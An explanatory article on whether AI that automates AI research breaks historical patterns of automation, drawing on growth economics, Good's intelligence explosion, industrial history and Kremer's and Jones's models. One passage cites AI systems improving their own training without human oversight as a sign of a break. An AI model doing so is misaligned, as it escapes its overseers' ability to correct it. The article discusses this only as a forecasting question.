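# Does AI that automates AI research break the comparison with earlier waves of automation?

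## What the argument says and which historical patterns it disputes

Automating AI research means using AI systems to do some or all of the work of developing AI, such as proposing ideas, writing code, running experiments and judging the results. Some researchers argue that this sets AI apart from every earlier wave of automation and makes the history of mechanisation a poor guide to it. Power looms made cloth and did not make better looms, but an AI system that does AI research helps to make its own successor. If that successor is a better researcher, it can help to make a still better one.

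### The record that forecasters use

The comparison is usually with four earlier waves of automation. From the late eighteenth century, textile machinery moved spinning and weaving from cottages into mills. Steam engines pumped water out of mines, and later powered mills, railways and ships. Electricity lit cities from the 1880s and let factory owners fit each machine with its own motor. From the mid-twentieth century, electronic computers took over calculation and record-keeping, and then much of communication.

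Forecasters draw three patterns from this record, about growth, adoption and jobs. The first is that growth in the leading economies has been steady. The Stanford economist Charles Jones, in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), puts US growth at roughly 2 per cent a year for the past 150 years. At that rate income doubles about every 35 years, and Benjamin Jones, in *AI in Research & Development*, estimates that American income per person is now 18 to 20 times its 1870 level. The combustion engine, antibiotics, the transistor and the internet did not visibly change the long-run rate. In a passage quoted in the Conversable Economist blog post *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Charles Jones adds that many of these inventions also automated some research tasks, for instance through better scientific instruments. Research has therefore been partly automated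 before without a visible change in the growth rate.

This steady growth can be interpreted in more than one way, though. Jones suggests in his lecture slides that the great inventions may have kept growth from slowing, in which case they had a large effect that the steady rate hides. Forecasts also depend on the period chosen. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) accepts that income per person in the most advanced economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, but points out that growth in total world output has accelerated significantly over the last 10,000 years.

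New technology has also taken decades to spread. This process, which economists call diffusion, includes the reorganisation that firms and households need before they can use a technology well. Jones estimates that electricity and computers each changed the economy over about fifty years. How long an invention keeps raising growth depends on the kind of invention. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) gives the light bulb as an example of an invention that raises productivity growth only while people are still adopting it. Once everyone has one, output per hour stays higher, but light bulbs no longer make it grow. General-purpose technologies, which spread widely and prompt many further inventions, raise growth for longer. Baily and colleagues regard AI's effect on the process of innovation as a crucial open question.

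As machines have taken over tasks, new occupations have followed. Industrialisation eliminated some trades and created work for mechanics, managers and machine operators, as Makrehchi (2025) recounts in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*. Workers were often displaced before the wider benefits arrived. The pattern therefore describes whole economies over long periods, and it does not imply that the people who lost the old jobs got the new ones.

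### From Good's ultraintelligent machine to the present argument

The claim that AI would escape such patterns dates back to at least 1965. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, published that year, the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good reasoned that such a machine could design better machines. An "intelligence explosion" would then "unquestionably" follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more likely than not that the machine would be built before 2000. Vernor Vinge's 1990s essay *Technological Singularity* repeated the passage and brought the idea to a wider public.

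Good's missed date does little to weaken his reasoning, but his claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow is too strong. Even if a machine can design a better machine, each further improvement might be harder to make, so that each gain is smaller than the last. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by the economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), makes this objection to Good directly. An explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find, or if the whole process is limited by a bottleneck, an input that nothing else can replace.

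Growth economists had already incorporated Good's idea into their theory. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones distinguish the use of AI in the ordinary production of goods and services from its use in creating new ideas and technologies. A machine that produces goods, such as the power loom, raises output, but the effect levels off once every mill has one. A machine that produces ideas can keep raising output as long as it produces new ones, and if some of those ideas improve the machine, the process reinforces itself.

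The fullest recent statement of the argument is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Its 22 contributors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose research is at issue. They concede that past technologies also had feedback loops, such as better computer chips powering better tools for designing chips. But AI may differ in how much of the next generation it would produce. As AI systems replace people in a growing share of research tasks, each improvement in the software speeds up a larger part of the work that leads to the next improvement.

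Chan and colleagues estimate that full automation could give OpenAI alone the equivalent of 20 million researchers. They estimate that the company has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (a token is the fragment of text that a language model reads or writes at one step). In tests of AI research skill, models produced about 500,000 tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours, or one working day, and dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million. Allowing for a tenfold error in either direction, the range is 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of researchers the leading companies employ now. The estimate assumes that AI systems with expert ability would cost about as much to run as today's, and that all of the capacity would go to research. Under full automation, even the present pace of efficiency gains would increase this workforce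 a hundredfold within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

To show that the size of the workforce matters, Chan and colleagues ask what would happen if today's human researchers were ten times fewer or ten times slower. Progress would probably slow dramatically. That is a fair point, but a tenfold increase in researchers might not speed progress as much as a tenfold cut would slow it, because additional researchers may duplicate one another's work, as Chan and colleagues note. They also name four frictions that could hold the process back: diminishing returns to ideas (each further improvement in a field tends to need more research effort than the last), limits on computing power and data, tasks that resist automation, and steps that take time, such as long training runs. Given their concession about chips, their dispute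 with the historical pattern is about how much of the work AI does and how much each improvement adds to the next.

### The terms of the debate

In a feedback loop, the output of a process later becomes an input to the same process. Cunningham and colleagues observe that most technologies are arguably part of one. Sales of computers, for example, pay for research into better computers. Showing that AI is part of a feedback loop therefore does little to distinguish it from other technologies.

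Writers use "recursive self-improvement" to mean quite different things. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised the term in the 2000s while extending Good's argument. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, lists several meanings of the wider term "self-improvement": programs that revise their own answers, programs that train on data they have generated, agents that rewrite their own code, and systems that conduct AI research by themselves. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, whose scheme appears in *ReSI* (2026), uses "recursive" only when each new version is better at improving the versions after it.

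Even material about a single company uses "recursive self-improvement" in two senses. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) defines it as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". In Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, an article about Anthropic's research agenda published a month earlier, the term covered any AI contribution to faster AI research. Recursive self-improvement is already happening in this looser sense but, by Anthropic's own account, not in the strict one.

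In the loose sense, recursive self-improvement means that AI systems help make better AI systems, whatever share of the work they do and whether or not progress speeds up. This sense is the more useful one, provided that nobody reads too much into it. It doesn't require any single program to rewrite itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that the loop can run through people, automated tests and data centres, and warns that a growing AI share of the work does not by itself demonstrate sustained improvement. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) likewise says that weak loops of this kind are arguably already at work, but could fizzle out.

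Self-sustaining acceleration is a much stronger condition. It requires AI progress to keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers, the supply of computing power and other outside inputs stop growing. Those inputs are now growing fast. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at the leading AI companies doubled or tripled each year between 2023 and 2025. Rapid progress under these conditions does not show what would happen if staff and computing power stopped growing. Fully automating research would not guarantee acceleration either, because the gains from each round of research might not outweigh the rising difficulty of the next.

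Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic AI-driven speed-up that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Software alone can cause one only if the acceleration is self-sustaining, but that is not sufficient, because progress that sped up by a few per cent a year would be self-sustaining and still compress very little. Some economists, including Cunningham and colleagues, reserve the term for AI capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. This can happen in equations but not in physical systems, and Chan and colleagues note that the usual models break down at that extreme.

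Researchers can quantify these ideas using two measures. One is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to train an AI to a given level of capability. It doubles when a new method reaches the same level with half the computation. Cunningham and colleagues use GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, as a reference point. Between 2019 and 2026, better methods made it 700 times faster to train a model that matches GPT-2's accuracy in predicting text, an improvement of about two and a half times a year.

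Elasticity is the percentage change in an output that follows from a 1 per cent change in one input, with the other inputs held fixed. For an output Y and an input X,

elasticity = ∂ log Y / ∂ log X

An elasticity of 0.5 means that 10 per cent more research effort yields about 5 per cent more discoveries. Elasticities multiply along a chain of causes. Suppose that a gain in efficiency raises AI capability with an elasticity of 0.5, and that capability raises research output with an elasticity of 0.4. The combined elasticity is 0.2, so the feedback loop exists but is weak, with a 10 per cent gain in efficiency raising research output by about 2 per cent.

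### Software, chips and factories

AI systems can help to improve AI in three ways, which run at very different speeds. They can improve software, which covers algorithms, code, training data and the organisation of research. They can improve the design of chips so that each does more computation. Or they can help to build more chips, which requires factories, power supplies and data centres. An AI company can use improved software in its research almost immediately, whereas new hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction, as Chan and colleagues point out. *From AGI to ASI* adds that the limited speed of physical manufacturing dampens the feedback loop of AI improving AI.

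Software differs most sharply from the loom. Someone who designed a better loom had to wait for it to be built and then for mill owners to buy it, while a better program can run the same day on existing machines. Building chip factories looks far more like earlier industrial history.

### Which patterns might break

People who expect a break with the past base their argument on the automation of AI research. In his May 2026 essay *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark puts the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent or more. He expects a "nearly-impossible-to-forecast future" to follow. If he is right, historical averages are no longer useful for prediction, because they come from a time when people had to do the research.

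Others expect the old patterns to hold. Jones describes, as a possibility rather than a forecast, a "business as usual" scenario in which AI is the latest in a line of great ideas and keeps growth at 2 per cent for a while longer. The managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, who writes Conversable Economist, accepts that AI capabilities will keep growing very rapidly but still expects only a modest effect on total economic growth for a decade or two.

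Some patterns may break while others hold. Anthropic, which has every reason to stress the power of its technology, argues that even full recursive self-improvement, in the strict sense, would not immediately change how industry produces, how societies organise themselves or how markets work. Even with more intelligence, people would have to wait decades to learn what a drug does over decades of use, and they could not hold an election before the constitution permits it. Jones uses growth theory to reach a similar conclusion, that growth could explode, "but slowly". Makrehchi proposes separate tests for a break and for continuity, and both could be met in the same decade. AI systems that materially improved their own training without human oversight would be evidence of a break, while labour markets, schools and law that adapted within years would be evidence of continuity.

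A mixed outcome is possible because several steps lie between faster AI research and changes in the labour market. In the model that Cunningham and colleagues build, research effort raises algorithmic efficiency, and efficiency together with computing power raises what AI systems can do. Those capabilities then contribute to further research and, separately, to economic output. An AI system might become much better at finding faster algorithms, where a computer can easily check each result, but improve much less at the work that most firms pay for. AI research would then accelerate while output did not. Even a rise in output can come with more jobs or fewer, depending on which tasks the machines take over and what new work appears. A prediction of mass unemployment from automated AI research therefore depends on more research effort yielding better AI, better AI raising output, and the extra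 output coming from machines in place of people.

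## Earlier technologies that helped to produce themselves

Unlike the power loom, some machines of the same period helped to make more of their own kind. Steam engines pumped water out of the mines that supplied their coal, and lathes cut parts for new lathes. Automation had therefore contributed to its own production before AI. These cases vary in how much of the work the machines took over and how much growth followed.

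### Steam engines

Thomas Newcomen's first successful steam engine, built in 1712, pumped water out of a coal mine near Dudley in the English Midlands. Engines of this type burned so much fuel that they paid mainly at the pithead, where coal was cheapest. Draining a mine let miners dig deeper and extract more coal, some of which fuelled more engines. Steam engines soon also helped to make iron, which was used for their parts. The Coalbrookdale ironworks in Shropshire cast engine cylinders, and in the 1740s it began to use a steam engine to return water to the wheels that drove its furnace bellows. In 1776 James Watt and Matthew Boulton started up their first two commercial engines, one to drain a colliery and the other to blow air into a blast furnace belonging to John Wilkinson, the ironmaster whose boring mill had made Watt's accurate cylinders possible.

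Steam engines replaced horses, waterwheels and people in pumping water out of mines and blowing air into furnaces. Miners still cut the coal by hand, foundry workers still moulded the castings, and engineers still devised every design improvement. Those improvements came slowly. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that engines needed about 45 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour in the early eighteenth century and about 2 pounds by the late nineteenth, a halving roughly every 35 years.

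Growth in coal output did speed up for a time. Britain mined about 3 million tons in 1700, 15 million in 1800 and 225 million in 1900, so average growth rose from 1.6 per cent a year in the eighteenth century to 2.7 per cent in the nineteenth. Output peaked in 1913. Steam's effect on the whole economy was small and late. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts calculated in 2004 that steam added less than 0.05 percentage points a year to the growth of British output per worker before 1830. At its height, between 1850 and 1870, it added about 0.4 points, even counting railways and steamships.

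### Machine tools and robots

Machine tools, such as lathes, drills and milling machines, cut metal into accurate shapes. They are the clearest early case of machines that make machines. In chapter 15 of *Capital* (1867), Karl Marx argued that modern industry could not stand on its own feet until it began "to construct machines by machines". Craftsmen had built the first machines largely by hand. *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910* (Rosenberg, 1963) quotes Marx's remark that spinning mules and steam engines existed before anyone made them for a living.

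Marx singled out the slide rest, a holder that guides the cutting tool along the metal in place of the worker's hand. The London engineer Henry Maudslay perfected it around 1800 and combined it with a long master screw that moved the tool at a fixed rate. His lathe could cut accurate screws, including master screws for other lathes, which made those lathes accurate too. It automated the guiding of the tool, but people still designed the machine, set it up, filed the parts until they fitted and assembled them.

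In the United States, machine tools improved largely because of the industries that bought them. Rosenberg explains that until about 1840, machinery makers produced a wide range of goods for nearby customers, because machines were expensive to transport. As railways cut freight costs, firms could specialise. They sold to gunmakers, then to makers of sewing machines, bicycles and cars, all of whom needed to turn, drill, mill and grind metal. A solution found for one customer could therefore help another. For example, turret lathes developed for bicycle wheel hubs were later used to make crankpins for locomotives. After 1900 the car industry bought 25 to 30 per cent of all machine tools.

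Some of these solutions improved toolmaking itself. During the American Civil War, musket makers needed large numbers of twist drills. Workers filed the drills' spiral grooves by hand, so Joseph Brown, of the toolmaker Brown & Sharpe, built a milling machine to cut them. The same machine could cut gears for other machines. Rosenberg thought historians focused too much on dramatic breakthroughs and neglected the accumulation of small improvements like these.

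It is hard to say how much growth followed. Thomson, in *Understanding Machine Tool Development in the United States*, calls machine tools indispensable to the development of mechanised production between 1820 and 1930. But McDougall (1966), in *Machine Tool Output, 1861–1910*, found too few records of the industry's output in the late nineteenth century to trace its productivity with any confidence. However, the rise of machine tools did not visibly disturb the steady growth of American incomes.

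Industrial robots came closer to producing themselves. Since 2001, the Japanese manufacturer Fanuc has run a factory near Mount Fuji where robots build other robots. It reportedly produces about 50 a day and can operate for up to 30 days without supervision. Machines do much of the machining and assembly, while Fanuc's engineers design the robots and program and repair the production line. Judging by sales, robots that build robots have not been enough to cause runaway growth. The International Federation of Robotics, a trade body, counted about 553,000 new industrial robots worldwide in 2022 and about 542,000 in 2024. The 2024 figure was more than twice that of 2014, but sales were no longer rising. Fanuc could presumably have built robots faster, but it had no reason to without more buyers.

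### Computers that design computers

Bresnahan (2019), in *Technological change in ICT*, applies Rosenberg's account to the information technology of the twentieth and twenty-first centuries and points out that technologists are the main customers in some parts of the market. Chip designers, for example, use computers to design the chips for the next computers.

In 1971 Intel released the 4004, a processor with about 2,300 transistors. Its engineers had drawn the layout by hand, but software gradually took over this work. From the 1970s, designers could simulate a circuit before anyone built it. By the late 1980s they could write a description of what a circuit should do and have a program convert it into a network of logic gates. Other programs placed the components and routed the wires between them. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, has 80 billion transistors, far more than any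 team could draw. People still decide what a chip is for, choose its overall structure and check that the design is right. Manufacturing the chip also takes a factory that costs billions of dollars.

From the 4004 to the H100, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 25 times in 51 years, or once every two years. The pace did not quicken as computers took over more of the design work, and chip companies had to increase their research effort many times over to maintain it. Still, progress would surely have slowed without this automation, because nobody could have designed the later chips by hand.

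In 2021 Google researchers described in *Nature* an AI system, later named AlphaChip, that arranges the large blocks of a chip. They reported that in under six hours it produced layouts as good as or better than those on which engineers spent months. Google has used it for several generations of the chips on which it trains its AI models, including AlphaChip's successors, so AI software is improving the hardware it runs on. The gains were modest. Google reported that, for three generations of chips, AlphaChip's layouts had wiring about 3 to 6 per cent shorter than those of its human experts. Other researchers disputed how good the method was, and a group led by Andrew Kahng at the University of California, San Diego, found in 2023 that older optimisation methods often did as well or better. Google replied that the group had not trained the system in advance, as it should have. Even if Google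 is right, arranging the blocks is only one of many steps in making a chip.

Compilers can produce themselves more fully than any machine tool can. A compiler translates a program from a language convenient for people into instructions that a processor can run. In 1957 IBM released one of the first widely used compilers, for the language Fortran, which cut the number of statements programmers had to write to about a twentieth. In 1962 Tim Hart and Mike Levin at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote a compiler for the language Lisp in Lisp. It could translate its own source code and so produce a working copy of itself.

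When programmers write a new version of a compiler that produces faster programs, they first translate it with the old compiler. The result is a slow program that produces fast ones. They then use this program to translate the same source code again, which makes the compiler itself fast. Repeating the step a third time produces exactly the same program as the second. Developers of GCC, a widely used compiler, use this as a test and treat any difference between the second and third versions as a sign of an error. Recompiling the compiler with itself therefore gives one extra gain, and there are no more until a person has another idea. In 1998 the computer scientist Todd Proebsting estimated that, at the pace of past progress, better compilers doubled the speed of programs only once every 18 years, or about 4 per cent a year.

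AI research had its own example before capable language models existed. Training a neural network requires formulas, called gradients, for how each adjustment to the network changes its errors. Researchers used to work these out by hand for every new type of network, which was slow and prone to mistakes. Software such as Theano then derived the formulas automatically, though researchers still had to design the networks. *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* credits such software with opening deep learning to many more people. Together with large datasets and faster chips, this helped start the deep learning boom.

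### A method of inventing

The tools described so far each took over a particular task. Hybrid corn was closer to a way of speeding up invention in general, though only within one field. Plant breeders produce it by inbreeding separate lines of maize for several generations and then crossing them, which gives a more productive plant. In a 1957 study of its spread across the United States, the economist Zvi Griliches called it "the invention of a method of inventing". Breeders could use the method to develop a new variety for each region, instead of selling a single superior seed everywhere.

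Farmers in Iowa adopted hybrid seed within a few years in the late 1930s, while farmers in Alabama had to wait about a decade longer, partly because breeders turned to the most profitable markets first. Breeders chose the lines, made the crosses and judged the results in the field themselves.

American corn yields stayed at about 26 bushels per acre from the 1860s until the late 1930s. They then rose by about 0.8 bushels a year, and since the mid-1950s they have risen by about 1.9 bushels a year. Fertiliser and machinery account for part of this increase. The annual gain of 1.9 bushels was about 4 per cent of the yield in the mid-1950s but is only about 1 per cent now. Percentage growth therefore jumped and then declined, even though breeders kept the method and refined it.

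### How much a partial loop adds

In most of these cases machines supplied only some of what it took to make more machines. How much that is worth can be calculated. Suppose that machines account for a share s of the cost of making a machine, and that labour and materials account for the rest. Let p be the price of a machine, w the price of the other inputs, and A the productivity of the machine makers, meaning how much they produce from given inputs. If the cost shares stay constant, then, leaving out a constant,

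log p = s log p + (1 − s) log w − log A

The price p appears on both sides because machine makers have to buy machines too. Collecting the terms in p gives

log p = log w − log A / (1 − s)

If the prices of other inputs stay the same, a 1 per cent gain in productivity lowers the price of machines by 1/(1 − s) per cent.

Adding up the savings step by step gives the same result. A 1 per cent gain first makes machines 1 per cent cheaper. Since machines are also an input, this lowers the cost of making the next ones by a further s per cent, then by s² per cent, and so on. The total saving is 1 + s + s² + … per cent, which comes to 1.25 per cent when s = 0.2 and 2 per cent when s = 0.5.

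Each round lowers the price of machines by less than the one before, so the total fall is finite. The price then settles at a lower level until someone makes another improvement. If engineers raise productivity by 1 per cent every year, the loop with s = 0.5 makes the price fall by 2 per cent every year, which is twice as fast as without the loop but still a constant rate. Partial loops like this are compatible with two centuries of steady growth.

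The multiplier rises steeply as s approaches 1, from 10 at s = 0.9 to 100 at s = 0.99. It therefore matters a great deal whether AI systems come to do half of the work of AI research or nearly all of it. Moving from 80 to 90 per cent doubles the multiplier, while moving from 10 to 20 per cent raises it by only an eighth. The formula describes the price of a product, not the discovery of ideas, so it should not be applied to research too literally, but it shows why automating the last few human tasks can have a larger effect than automating all the earlier ones.

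At s = 1 the formula gives no finite answer, because machines then need nothing but other machines. Even then, growth would not necessarily accelerate. If a robot builds one copy of itself a year and no resource runs out, the number of robots doubles every year, which is rapid growth at a constant rate. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) explain in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* that growth accelerates only if each doubling takes less time than the previous one, even though it requires twice as large an increase. This would happen if a larger number of robots also discovered better ways to build robots. Acceleration therefore needs a loop in which more output leads to more ideas, and at least one such loop has existed.

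### The loop between people and ideas

For most of history, a larger population had more potential inventors, and better techniques let the land feed more people. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, built a simple model of this feedback and tested it on population estimates covering a million years.

The model combines two assumptions. The first, which goes back to Thomas Malthus, is that technology limits population. When a better plough or crop raises incomes, more children survive, and the population grows until income per person has fallen back to its old level. The second is that each person has the same small chance of inventing something, however many other people there are, and that everyone can use an invention once it exists. Twice as many people therefore produce twice as many inventions.

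In symbols, let N be the population, A the level of technology and α a number between 0 and 1. With a fixed amount of land, total output is

Y = A N^α

Income per person is then A N^(α−1), which falls as the land becomes crowded. If population always adjusts to keep income at its old level, N is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)), and

growth rate of N = (growth rate of A) / (1 − α)

Under the assumption about ideas, technology grows at the rate gN, where g stands for the inventiveness of each person. Putting the two together gives

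growth rate of N = gN / (1 − α)

In Kremer's model, the growth rate of the population is proportional to its size, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into a finite period, and the equation gives an infinite population at a definite date. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. Bacteria with plenty of food grow at a constant rate instead, so each doubling takes the same time.

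Davidson and colleagues list the doublings of the actual population, in round numbers:

| Year | World population | Years until it doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 million | 1,100 |
| 1100 | 400 million | 660 |
| 1760 | 800 million | 140 |
| 1900 | 1.6 billion | 60 |
| 1960 | 3.2 billion | 40 |
| 2000 | 6.4 billion | not yet doubled |

Population growth also sped up in Kremer's longer series. It averaged about 0.0003 per cent a year in the earliest period, which began a million years ago, and 0.0045 per cent after 10,000 BC. The rate was 0.06 per cent in the two centuries after the year 1, 0.23 per cent after 1650 and 2 per cent in the 1960s. Across 37 periods, each additional billion people was associated with a growth rate about half a percentage point higher. This regression does not prove that larger populations produced more inventions, but if population had no effect on technology,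 there should have been no link between population size and growth.

Kremer also found something close to a natural experiment. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice sheets raised the seas and separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island. If more people have more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced faster. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology and nearly 5 people per square kilometre. The Americas, with cities and elaborate calendars, had about 0.4, and Australia had about 0.03. Tasmania had lost the ability to make bone tools, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. If size made no difference, the chance of the four inhabited regions ranking in this order would be 1 in 24.

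This is suggestive, but it rests on only four or five regions, which also differed in other ways, including the plants and animals that people could domesticate. The model also underestimated population density in the Americas. When Kremer set it to match the Old World, it predicted about 0.06 people per square kilometre for the Americas, roughly a sixth of his estimate of the actual density.

Kremer also considered a possibility that bears directly on AI, that technology had accelerated by itself, with each invention making the next ones easier, and population had merely followed. To fit the ancient figures, this effect would have to be so strong that doubling the level of technology made technology grow eight times as fast. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War without any such acceleration.

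In a version of the model that fits both ancient and modern growth, Kremer estimated that inventions become harder to find, so that with a constant population, doubling the level of technology would cut its growth rate by about a third. Growth still accelerated for most of history because each improvement also increased the number of inventors. Diminishing returns to ideas therefore do not rule out acceleration if the supply of researchers grows fast enough to outweigh them.

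### Doubts about the ancient figures

Population figures for 10,000 BC are estimates, since nobody counted people then. Kremer took most of his figures from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's 1978 *Atlas of World Population History*. In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, Guinnane argues that for most countries the atlas's numbers before 1500, and many of the later ones, are little more than guesses, and that research relying on them misses decades of better estimates.

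Kremer anticipated some of this, arguing that random errors would tend to hide the pattern rather than create it, since an estimate that is too low in one period makes the growth that follows look too high. He also obtained similar results from three other sets of estimates. This defence is reasonable against random mistakes but weaker against guesses that share an idea of how the past must have looked, and several sets of estimates can repeat the same guess. Kremer thought McEvedy and Jones had pictured population rising after great inventions and then levelling off, which would work against his result.

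A separate study supports the Malthusian half of the model. In *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, Ashraf and Galor (2011) compared countries before the industrial age and found that those with better land and technology had more people per square kilometre, but their people were not noticeably richer. The study's population figures come largely from the same atlas, so this evidence is not fully independent.

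Researchers who accept that growth sped up disagree about how. *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a forum post by Ben Garfinkel, questions whether growth rose in proportion to the size of the economy before the twentieth century. Garfinkel suspects that growth may have been irregular within each era, up to some rough maximum. The economist Robin Hanson describes a few separate eras, each with its own steady growth rate. David Roodman, who modelled the history of world output for the foundation Open Philanthropy, replied to Garfinkel that strict proportionality was not the important point. Growth still accelerates towards infinity even if the growth rate rises more slowly than output. Roodman's estimate for the past 12,000 years implies that a doubling of world output raised its growth rate by nearly half.

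But Roodman conceded that growth may have come in bursts. Fitted to data up to 1700, his model gave only about a one-in-ten chance of output as high as it was in 1820. He also doubted whether sophisticated mathematics could add much when the data were so bad. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* similarly concludes that the record is a reasonable but ambiguous fit with an accelerating loop. Population grew far faster in 1000 than in the Stone Age, and far faster still in 1900. That broad pattern is much more certain than any particular curve fitted to the data.

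### Why the acceleration ended

In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to 24 estimates of world population and predicted in *Science* that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. On such a curve, each doubling takes half the time that remains. With 66 years to go, the next doubling should have taken about 33 years. Shendruk (2026) points out in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that the population should have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

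In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains that the exact date was a joke. It was von Foerster's birthday, and the calculation had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. But the curve was no worse than many serious forecasts. The historian Alan MacEachern, whom Gibbs also interviewed, says it gave fairly accurate figures until about 1993, although the growth rate had peaked in the 1960s. The table of doublings doesn't show this peak, because growth was still faster on average between 1960 and 2000 than between 1900 and 1960. A forecaster who checked only the size of the population would have noticed the change about 25 years late.

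Kremer attributes the end of the acceleration to the loop's own success, not to famine or overcrowding. People can raise only so many children, which limits how fast a population can grow, but in his model technology keeps improving faster as the population rises. Eventually output grew faster than the population, and income per person began to rise. In the nineteenth century its growth increased from about 0.5 to 2 per cent a year.

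Extra income helped more children survive when people were poor, but at higher incomes parents had fewer children. Kremer lists several reasons that economists have suggested, including that parents with higher wages lose more income when they spend time raising a child, especially as women's earnings rise, and that parents invest more in each child's education. Fernández-Villaverde (2026), in *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It*, attributes the worldwide fall in fertility to modern life, which makes it cheap to have no children and expensive to have a third. The global birth rate is now about half what it was in 1960. An analysis covered in IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026) concludes that people are now probably having too few children to replace themselves, for the first time in history.

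So new ideas kept raising output, but higher output stopped leading to more people. Rocha (2026), who discussed the paper with von Foerster, recalls in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's “doomsday” equation* that von Foerster meant it partly as a warning against extrapolating from systems that can adapt. Still, hyperbolic growth can describe a process for a long time before it ceases to fit, as Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*.

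People who expect a break with the past think AI could restore the link between greater output and more workers. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, argue that if AI systems can replace human workers, investment can again increase the number of workers, as better harvests once did. Rich societies do not raise more children just because they can afford to, but a company with more computing power can run more AI researchers the same day, without waiting twenty years for them to grow up. That removes the obstacle that ended the acceleration of population growth, but the additional researchers would still have to find new ideas faster than those ideas became harder to find.

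## When automated research speeds itself up and when it slows

In 1995 Charles Jones published an equation that describes this race between more researchers and harder ideas. In the notation that Ord uses, it is

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of a technology, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive they are.

The exponent λ allows for wasted effort. When more people work on a problem at once, some of them duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results, which economists call stepping on toes. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.6, they make progress only about 1.5 times as fast.

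The exponent β stands for diminishing returns to ideas, also known as fishing out, because researchers tend to catch the easy ideas first. Its effect is clearer after dividing both sides by A, which gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ L^λ / A^β

With a fixed number of researchers, each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β. If β is 0.5, growth falls by 29 per cent with each doubling. Kremer estimated that, with a constant population, a doubling of technology would cut its growth rate by about a third, which corresponds to a β of about 0.6.

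As long as people do the research, L depends mainly on population, education and budgets. If L stops rising, the technology still improves, but by a smaller percentage each year. Growth stays steady only if L^λ rises as fast as A^β, which means that

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of L

The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r. If r is 2, technology doubles twice for each doubling of research effort. On this account, the American economy grew steadily because the number of researchers kept rising, and growth would have slowed otherwise. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), add that it is hard to explain with many rival models why growth did not accelerate as the number of researchers rose.

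### When AI supplies the researchers

Suppose that AI systems do all of the research on AI software. Let A now be the efficiency of that software, meaning how much research work it does per unit of computing power, and let C be the computing power available. The supply of research labour is then

L = C × A

When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

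dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

and dividing by A gives

growth rate of A = δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

If computing power is fixed, each doubling of efficiency speeds up research by a factor of 2^λ, because there are more researchers, and slows it by a factor of 2^β, because the remaining ideas are harder. Growth therefore accelerates if λ > β (equivalently, if r > 1), stays constant if λ = β, and slows down if λ < β.

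Computing power and the constant δ affect how fast progress is, but not whether it accelerates. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar result using a reproduction number like the one epidemiologists use for infections. The number compares how much a gain in AI capability raises later research productivity with how quickly further progress becomes harder. Small gains grow from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1, and fade if it is below 1. Spending more on research can speed up progress without pushing the number above 1. Progress may also look ordinary for some time after the number passes 1.

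Ord uses r for the whole exponent 1 + λ − β, while empirical studies mostly estimate λ/β. Each exceeds 1 exactly when the other does, but their values differ away from that threshold. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.2, for example, λ/β is 3 and Ord's r is 1.4.

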